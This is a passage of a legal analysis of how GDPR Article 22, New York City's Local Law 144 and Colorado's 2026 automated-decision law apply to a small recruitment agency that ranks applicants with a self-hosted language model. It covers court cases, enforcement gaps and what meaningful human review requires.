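Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Although the article describes a right, people do not have to invoke it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union called the article a prohibition in principle. An authority can therefore act against the agency even if no applicant has objected.

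A firm may still leave the decision to a machine in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the firm and the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 22 normally requires human involvement before a decision, but where one of these two exceptions applies, it requires human review only on request.

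The agency would struggle to use the exceptions. The data protection authorities accepted in their joint 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically. But one recruiter can read 2,000 CVs in 67 hours, which is tedious but possible. The contract must also be between the applicant and the agency, but most successful applicants sign with one of its clients. Consent must be freely given, which applicants can hardly do if they fear that refusing will cost them the job.

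Article 22 is stricter than the AI Act's oversight article about how many cases a person must review. Under the AI Act, a recruiter might check only a sample, but Article 22 protects each person separately, so reading one applicant's CV does not meet the requirement for the next. If a recruiter reads 500 of the 2,000 CVs and the agency rejects the other 1,500 on the model's ranking alone, it has made 1,500 solely automated decisions. Reading all 2,000 at €30 an hour costs about €2,000 a batch, or €24,000 a year, four times as much as reading 500.

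### How the Amsterdam courts examined human review

The 2018 guidelines also describe what counts as real human involvement. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), summarises the test as requiring that the involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. Two Amsterdam courts applied this idea to the same Uber procedure and reached opposite results.

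Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, for alleged fraud. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, brought the appeal in support of the drivers and their union, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. The drivers did not know how the decisions had been made. Uber acknowledged in court that software had flagged them but argued that people had made the decisions.

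Uber said that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal under internal protocols and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as proof of meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary.

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned that finding. It held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber could not point to a single case in which the Kraków-based team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account, although its closing paragraph wrongly says that the court found meaningful intervention. Uber also failed to explain how well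 qualified the reviewers were. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court treated three of the four closures as solely automated.

The two courts differed mainly over proof. The District Court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference to somebody. The appeal ruling matters more for the agency because it addresses who bears the risk when outsiders cannot see the review. The GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles. If other courts follow the Amsterdam appeal ruling, an agency that keeps no notes of its reviews will probably lose. Useful evidence would include recruiters' comments on individual applicants, a list of the rankings they changed, and emails asking applicants for clarification.

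In two linked cases, six drivers sought data from Uber and three sought data from its competitor Ola. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal counted several routine operations as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. No person took part in these operations, so there was no human review to assess. The court ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their approximate weight, and ruled that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

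Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The Austrian authority had granted an explanation in 2020 in a case where a human took part. Under the Amsterdam reading, the agency can refuse to explain its model if it maintains that a recruiter made the decision. The applicant then has to challenge the recruiter's role without knowing how the model works.

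### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in October 2018. After the authority rejected her complaint, she went to court, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

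The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the client "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the loan applicant, OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

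If the agency sends its model's scores to a client who interviews only the top ten candidates, the client has drawn strongly on the ranking. Under the judgment, the agency has then made a decision about everyone ranked lower, even though a person at the client chose whom to hire. When the agency itself sends the rejection letters, it is the decision-maker even without SCHUFA. The gap that concerned the judges does not arise in that case, because the agency both built the model and uses the result.

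The ruling leaves open the main question about human review, which is how closely a bank employee must examine a score before the decision counts as human. The CJEU did not have to answer it because the question from Wiesbaden already described the scoring as automated. The court's test is how much the score influences the decision. If the agency's recruiters confirm the bottom 1,950 places in almost every batch, a court could use the same reasoning to find that their review was only a formality. But recruiters who agree with a good model after reading the CVs would produce the same figures, so the agency would again need evidence of what its recruiters did.

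### What an applicant can find out

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. Nobody suggested that a person had reviewed the result, so the dispute was about what information she was entitled to.

CK complained to the Austrian authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. In October 2019, a court confirmed that the company had failed to do so. The company still disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the matter closed. CK sued again. The Vienna court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that had cost her the contract, and referred the case to the CJEU.

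The CJEU's judgment of February 2025 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a mathematical formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The controller must provide it even if the system is complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the controller claims that trade secrets prevent disclosure, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person can see.

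When a language model writes a score and a short reason, the reason may not be what produced the score, so it does not provide such an explanation. But the agency could test the model by changing one fact in the CV at a time and ranking it again. At 11 seconds a run, 20 variations take less than four minutes. Self-hosting makes the test more reliable because the agency can keep the exact version of the model it used.

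Applicants also have a right to a copy of their personal data, which does not depend on Article 22. This right covers data that the controller has generated itself, such as CK's credit profile, so it also covers the model's score and comments on an applicant. A rejected applicant can therefore request them by email, even if a recruiter read every CV.

These rights are limited in practice. CK complained about a €10 contract and still had no proper explanation more than five years after she won in court, and few job applicants would persist for that long.

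### Fines and complaints

The largest penalty under Article 22 also concerns Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined it €824,990,000 for automatically closing drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, either temporarily on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority CNIL, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this and has appealed. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent closures and that only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

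The case began in 2020, when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. A Swiss digital rights group had helped them request their data from Uber, and those requests eventually led to the investigation. The authorities took six years to reach a decision, even with a large group of complainants who all worked for the same company.

Job applicants are in a weaker position than drivers. A driver whose app stops working knows that something happened and can discuss it with colleagues. The 1,950 people whom the agency rejects don't know each other, and most will never apply there again.

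The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, counted 414 new cross-border cases and €1.15 billion in fines for 2025. Ireland imposed almost half of that sum, nearly all of it in a single decision against TikTok, according to PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026). These totals cover the whole GDPR and do not show how many decisions concerned Article 22 or how many small firms paid a fine. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, found more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and official opinions on automated decisions for its 2022 report *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*. That is a small number for four years across Europe, and it includes cases in which the firm won.

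Complaints to the authorities also rose considerably in 2025, a record year for many of them, according to MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints that year, up from 555, and Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* links the increase to AI tools. Most of these complaints were inadmissible. Making it easier to complain could help rejected applicants, but an authority that spends its time sorting complaints has less left for inspections. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *GDPR in practice* (2024), based on interviews with the authorities' staff, had already found that many authorities lacked the people and money to do their work.

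The maximum fine for breaking Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and small firms don't get the lower cap they have under the AI Act. But any fine must be proportionate. The agency saves €24,000 a year if nobody reads the CVs. If the chance of a fine were 1% a year, the fine would have to exceed €2.4 million to outweigh that saving, and the agency's turnover is only €3 million. No authority would fine it that much for a first offence, so the GDPR's fines deter the agency no better than the AI Act's.

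### What self-hosting removes from the paper trail

A firm that sends CVs to a hosted model normally needs a written contract with the hosting company, which becomes its processor under the GDPR. The contract must specify the data and the purpose, and the processor must keep its own records and help the firm answer requests. If the servers are outside the EU, the firm also needs a legal basis for the transfer. An inspector can read these documents, and the authority can also question the hosting company.

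Self-hosting lawfully removes all of them, and it also prevents some violations of the law. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data outside the EU without proper protection, a breach that can't happen on the agency's workstation. A privacy adviser might therefore recommend self-hosting, even though it makes a firm harder to inspect.

The agency itself must still tell applicants about automated decisions when it collects their data, and answer requests for access, normally within a month. It must also keep a record of its processing, because the exemption for firms with fewer than 250 employees does not cover processing done every month. Before the first run, it must assess the impact on applicants' rights, since it evaluates people systematically and bases important decisions on the result, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The assessment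 usually stays in the agency's files, so the authority sees it only on request.

Data protection authorities can demand information and enter premises, much as the AI Act's inspectors can, so finding the model on the workstation would be easy. Reconstructing what happened to one applicant eight months earlier would be harder. The GDPR sets no minimum period for keeping the model's logs and requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need, so an agency could have a good reason for having no logs left. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs will partly close this gap from December 2027. Until then, authorities have to rely on firms' duty under the GDPR to demonstrate compliance.

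Self-hosting creates another legal problem for the agency, because fine-tuning on past placements is itself a use of personal data. Those candidates sent their CVs to find a job, and the agency needs a legal basis for training a model on them. In a class action over a similar practice, a foundation asked a Dutch court in 2026 to make Uber stop training its algorithms on drivers' data and destroy the data it had used, according to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim. The foundation also seeks compensation, and its economists estimated the drivers' losses from trip data obtained through access requests. The agency's candidates could also use access requests to ask whether their CVs were in the training set.

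### Whether human reviewers correct a flawed system

All of these cases assume that a real human review would have protected people better. Experiments give reasons to doubt that.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. Both groups followed the advice equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the participants' own prejudices still influenced them. In later interviews, participants put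 their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed that preference in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters, who might be more careful, but the Commission's study gives little reason to expect that.

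Better AI may make human oversight worse. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 recruiters each assessed 44 CVs with AI help of differing quality. Those with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one because they made less effort. Recruiters who know that their agency's small model makes mistakes might therefore supervise it better than recruiters with an excellent model would, at least until they get used to it.

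Discrimination is particularly hard to catch one CV at a time. If a model gives women slightly lower scores, each ranking looks reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the scores of hundreds of applicants. Testing the model before use would protect applicants from this better than 67 hours of reading, and the agency can run such a test as easily as a large vendor can.

Human intervention can still be useful despite the experiments' results, because their participants judged only what was on the screen and heard nothing from the applicant. Under Article 22, the applicant can contest a decision and add information, such as a qualification that the model misread, and a specific objection gives the reviewer a reason to look again. A reviewer who has to sign a decision can also be questioned about it later, as happened with Uber, whose lawyers had no examples to offer. The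 duty is therefore worth enforcing to correct individual errors and ensure accountability, but an authority that checks only whether a recruiter was present will leave a biased ranking largely unchanged.

### Changes in the UK and the EU

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the standard from the 2018 guidelines into law. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which makes a quick approval of the model's ranking hard to defend as meaningful.

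The UK has also weakened the prohibition. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, a firm can fully automate it if it has a lawful basis, informs people about the decision, and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. An agency in Leeds could therefore reject 1,950 applicants without anyone reading their CVs and have a recruiter review only those who object. It would need to be careful with CVs that mention an illness or a trade union, because these details may count as sensitive data.

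In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, separate from the AI Act amendments in the same Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would turn Article 22 from a right with exceptions into a list of conditions under which firms may make automated decisions. Firms could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint opinion on the whole proposal in February 2026. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*, they supported simpler rules but had serious concerns about narrowing data protection.

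Under the Commission's wording, it would no longer matter that a recruiter could have read every CV. The agency would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract between itself and the applicant. This is easier for an agency that employs temporary staff than for one that only introduces candidates to clients.

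## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor to compare applicants' scores. Comparing hundreds of scores can reveal a bias that a recruiter reading one CV at a time would miss. The law is a disclosure rule rather than an oversight rule, because it does not require anyone to supervise the software or review its decisions. It is useful here because it applies to ordinary employers, and because academic researchers and state auditors have measured how well it works.

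### What an employer has to do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law covers employers and employment agencies, and applies to screening at any stage of hiring. An employment agency with its office in the city is covered even when the job is elsewhere.

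The agency needs an independent audit before it first uses its tool and every year after that, and it must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and what the tool assesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) also lists a right to opt out, but DCWP's guidance requires only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as for a disability. An employer does not otherwise have to offer a human alternative.

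The audit compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the agency, and the model's top 50 contains 30 men and 20 women. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio:

Men: 30 / 1,000 = 3%
Women: 20 / 1,000 = 2%
Impact ratio for women: 2% / 3% = 0.67

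Under the four-fifths rule in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The agency would have to publish the 0.67 ratio, but Local Law 144 would let it keep using the model unchanged. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If DCWP counted each tool as one violation, an agency that used one tool to rank a batch of applicants on one day each month would owe at most $18,000 a year (12 × $1,500). If DCWP counted each applicant who received no notice, a single batch of 2,000 such applicants would lead to at least $1 million in fines (2,000 × $500).

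### How a human reviewer takes a tool outside the law

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and DCWP's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or similar output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion from other sources, including a person's.

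An agency that rejects 1,950 people on the ranking alone is covered. If it then adopts a policy that gives the model's score 30% of the weight in each decision, the recruiter's impression of the CV 35% and the client's wish list 35%, then on paper it no longer needs an audit, a summary or a notice. But the recruiter may see the score before forming an impression. The University of Washington experiment suggests that people tend to follow such scores, so a score with a nominal 30% weight could determine most decisions. An investigator could argue that the score outweighed everything else, but would have to find out how the recruiter formed each impression.

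According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the drafters narrowed the law's scope at a late stage. Guru Sethupathy, co-founder of the audit company FairNow, told SHRM that the law is easy to get around because it is hard for an investigator to prove that no human was involved. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes the same loophole. Both accounts slightly exaggerate the loophole, because the law covers a tool that carries the most weight even if a person makes the final decision. Some employers seem to make the same mistake. Wright and colleagues found companies stating on their websites that they did not rely solely on such tools, which isn't enough to avoid the law.

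The exit could do some good, because an employer that really reduces the weight of the score gives applicants more human judgement, which is roughly the aim of an oversight rule. But the employer alone decides whether it has done so. It does not have to file its reasoning, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. At a meeting with the audit industry, DCWP advised employers, only as a compliance tip, to keep records of their tools and of the other methods they used to evaluate candidates.

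European law treats human review differently. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, human involvement does not affect whether a hiring tool is high-risk. Genuine human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Amsterdam appeal court expected Uber to prove that involvement. In New York, an employer can decide for itself that its recruiters outweigh the software and publish nothing.

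### What 155 students could find

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. Most of these employers came from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, and the rest were leading internship providers and firms from an earlier pilot. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

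The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no hiring software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its software. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have chosen not to publish its audit, or may have put its documents where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot tell how many are breaking the law because they do not know how many it covers.

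The employers' replies suggest that the law's effect depends heavily on how employers interpret it. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said it did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The law changed that company's practice, but it is unknown whether applicants were better off without the software.

The published audits probably also overrepresent good results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, since the fine may cost less than the discrimination suit that the result could support.

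### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits local governments, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP received only two complaints in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance templates. This is partly because the complaints system worked poorly. When state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. RiskTemplate puts the sample at 12 calls, which is too few for a precise rate but enough to show a serious fault. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the breach, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

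Misrouted calls cannot fully explain the low number of complaints. Even if the hotline also lost three-quarters of the real ones, there would have been only about eight in two years. DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 2,494 complaints under the city's other worker protection laws in 2025 alone, including 525 about paid time off. Employees know when their employer refuses them sick pay, but rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. Applicants complain so seldom that DCWP cannot rely on their complaints to find breaches.

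DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies published the results. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP had taken the companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of firms with published audits. The check therefore missed the worst offenders, companies that ignored the law completely.

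The department had already explained to the city council why enforcement was weak. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first" approach. DCWP accepted ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, get technical help from the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it saw no evidence of widespread breaches, and declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them.

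Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to search for violations on its own initiative, while the state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely uses it. If the auditors are right, DCWP relies on complaints as a matter of policy, which a new commissioner could change without new legislation.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become generally more aggressive. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy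 emphasises enforcing existing laws. Even so, there appear to be no publicly reported fines under Local Law 144 in 2026.

DCWP can take action against employment agencies. In 2026, it announced legal action against three of them for charging job seekers illegal advance fees. One, CMP Employment Agency, has been ordered to pay $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 to its customers. These cases are weak evidence that DCWP could catch an agency that ranks people secretly, because the customers knew they had paid a fee. DCWP also describes all three as major agencies, so they may be much larger than a firm of 20 people.

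### The agency with its own model

Local Law 144 makes the user of a tool responsible for the audit, so the agency would be responsible even though its model has no vendor. Complying would be harder for it than for an agency that buys a product, because a first-time user of a commercial tool can rely on an audit that used data from the vendor's other customers. The agency's model has no other users, so an audit before the first run would have to use test data. The CVs on which the agency fine-tuned the model would make a poor test because the model has already learned from them. The auditor is also not allowed to guess applicants' sex or race from their names, so the agency would need CVs from people who had disclosed both.

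The law protects people who have applied for a specific position, and the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that it does not cover scanning a bank of CVs. So an agency may also need no audit if job seekers register with it in general and the model ranks the whole register whenever a client has a vacancy, however much weight the agency gives to the ranking.

If the agency ignores the law, DCWP would depend on a complaint. DCWP's guidance asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant cannot know when the tool is an unnamed script on an office workstation. The table separates the clues that are lost because the agency has no hiring-software vendor from those lost because it hosts the model itself.

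| Possible clue | Hiring tool from a vendor, run on the vendor's servers | General chatbot on a company's servers | The agency's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit on a vendor's website | Sometimes | No | No |
| Product name that an applicant might see | Sometimes | Unlikely | No |
| Customer record at an outside company | Yes | Yes, but it may not show that the agency ranks applicants | No |
| Logs at an outside company | Usually | Usually | No |
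| The agency's own audit and notice | Only if it accepts that the law applies | Only if it accepts that the law applies | Only if it accepts that the law applies |
| How much weight recruiters gave the score | Only the agency knows | Only the agency knows | Only the agency knows |

The missing vendor audit matters most under DCWP's current methods, because its checks have been of published audits. But an agency that pastes CVs into a hosted chatbot has no vendor audit either. Self-hosting itself removes only the customer record and the outside logs. These would help an investigator who already suspected the agency, although the city may struggle to get them from a company elsewhere. The record and logs would show only that the model ranked 2,000 people, and the agency could still claim that its recruiters gave the ranking little weight.

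Most of the weakness therefore exists with hosted tools too. Wright and colleagues found no audits from employment agencies, and could not confirm that any employer in their study had built its own tool. They recommend applying the law to any system that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by having someone nominally review the results, and a missing audit would be a clear breach once DCWP had found the tool.

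Someone would still have to ask about the tool to find it. DCWP already licenses many employment agencies, and could require each one to state at renewal whether software ranks its applicants and where that software comes from. A dishonest agency could lie, but 20 employees could contradict it. An agency that had never heard of Local Law 144 would learn about it from the renewal form.

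## Colorado's right to human review from 2027

From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado can ask for a human to reconsider an important decision that software helped make against them. New York City's law gives rejected applicants no such right. Colorado firms must also tell everyone they reject with the help of such software about the right to ask for human review, so applicants will know that software was involved.

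### From the 2024 Act to SB 26-189

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed both chambers in under two weeks, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. The law firm Davis Polk calls it decidedly narrower because it omits the old law's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Unlike New York City's law, it does not require a firm to compare scores across its applicants.

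The law has no exemption for small firms. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts it with California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. California's rules cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. An agency with $3 million in annual revenue that ranks 24,000 applicants a year falls below all three thresholds, but Colorado's law applies to it.

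The law regulates technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, regardless of who owns the computer it runs on. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The agency's model does both. If the agency used it only to summarise CVs, with no score or recommendation, the law would probably not apply.

### What the agency owes applicants

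Before using the model, the agency must give applicants clear notice of its use and explain how to get more information. A prominent notice on the application page is enough.

After an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, the agency has 30 days to send the applicant:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the part the model played in it;
- a simple way to ask for the model's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data used;
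- an explanation of the applicant's rights.

The agency already sends 1,950 rejection letters per batch, so a few more paragraphs cost almost nothing.

The applicant can then ask how to obtain and correct the personal data behind the decision. If the agency's records wrongly show that the applicant has no forklift licence, the agency must fix them. The applicant cannot demand that the agency correct the score itself, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

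Finally, the applicant can request a "meaningful human review" and a reconsideration of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a review takes 20 minutes, including the reply, and a recruiter costs $30 an hour, each review costs $10. Reading all 2,000 CVs at two minutes each would cost $2,000. Review on request is therefore cheaper if fewer than 200 of the 1,950 rejected applicants, or about 10%, ask for it, but nobody knows yet how many will.

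A recruitment agency may take 30 days to explain a rejection to a job applicant, and the first draft of the attorney general's rules allowed another 45 days to complete a review. By then the client has usually filled the job. The draft would have suspended the rejection during the review "where possible", but an agency can't make its client hold the job open.

### Who counts as a reviewer

The agency must designate a person with the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The law also requires that this person:

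- considers the relevant primary evidence available, which here means the CV and anything the applicant adds;
- has training in how to carry out the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

The ban on defaulting to the output is the hardest part to check, as with human involvement under the GDPR.

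The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) tried to make the standard testable. It barred automated tools from assisting in the review. Reviewers had to give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence, and firms had to record the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review and the evidence available. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinates. If the agency's director signs off every shortlist, the other 19 employees are all the director's subordinates, so the agency would have to rely on the words "whenever feasible". The department revised the draft before adopting the rules, so these details may have changed.

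One example in the draft would have allowed a much thinner review. A shop refuses a customer a credit card because the customer's credit score is below the threshold, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly without having to look at the underlying evidence. That makes some sense for a fixed threshold, but a language model has no comparable rule to check against. An agency that only confirmed that its model ran without errors would ignore the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence.

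### What the reviewer has to work from

The law requires the developer of a decision tool to give its users documents on the tool's purpose, training data and limitations, along with instructions for human review. The agency receives none of this material.

The agency is not a developer. Turning a general model into a hiring tool would normally make it one, but the law exempts a firm that builds a tool for internal purposes and does not make it available to others for such decisions. The agency probably keeps this exemption if it sends clients a shortlist, because they receive only the result, but probably loses it if it gives them a login to the ranking tool. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the same agency has the duties of both provider and deployer.

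The company that published the model does not have to provide documents unless it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the model for consequential decisions. The law also stops treating a publisher as the developer once an unconnected firm changes the model's intended use.

The agency has to tell applicants the model's name, version, developer and data sources only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". Under a literal reading, an agency that gets no information from a developer could leave all of this out. A court might disagree, because the limit presumably protects firms that cannot see inside a vendor's product, and the agency knows what it downloaded and which CVs it used.

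The limit does not apply to the duty to describe the decision and the model's role. Under the August draft, a firm failed this duty if it could not explain how the tool influenced the decision. The table shows what a reviewer could use.

| What the reviewer needs | With a hiring tool from a vendor | With the agency's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Primary evidence | The CV and the applicant's comments | The same |
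| Intended use | The vendor's statement | Whatever the employee who built the tool wrote down |
| Material limitations | The vendor's list of known limitations and risks | The publisher's general notes, with nothing on ranking applicants unless the agency runs its own tests |
| Categories of data | The vendor's description | The agency knows them: the CV, the job description and its own instructions |
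| Principal factors | The vendor's guidance, as far as trade secrets allow | The model's short written reason, which may not be the real one, and any tests the agency runs |

The reviewer must have sufficient information whether or not a developer supplied it. An agency that can't fill in the right-hand column therefore can't offer a review that meets the definition. In practice, it has to write its own documentation to answer the first request, although no provision requires this.

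The agency could reply that this is not commercially reasonable. The August draft listed as factors the firm's size, the cost of the review, the availability of qualified reviewers, and how serious and reversible the harm is. It also required the firm to prove its case with specific evidence. A 20-person firm could plausibly refuse a full technical audit of its model on these grounds. It would struggle to justify refusing to reread a CV, or to rerun the model with one fact changed at a time, which takes a few minutes.

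An agency that ranks applicants with a hosted general chatbot has the same problem, because the chatbot's developer hasn't marketed it for hiring.

### Whether the chatbot exclusion covers a downloaded model

The law excludes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer questions or generate content. The exclusion applies only if the technology is not contracted, advertised, configured or intended for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for such decisions.

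A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, does not meet the second condition because it lets people use the software for almost any purpose. Some publishers attach an acceptable use policy to their weights, and the agency could also write its own. Neither policy would help, because the agency fails the first condition by configuring the model to rank applicants. Its script also does not communicate with consumers.

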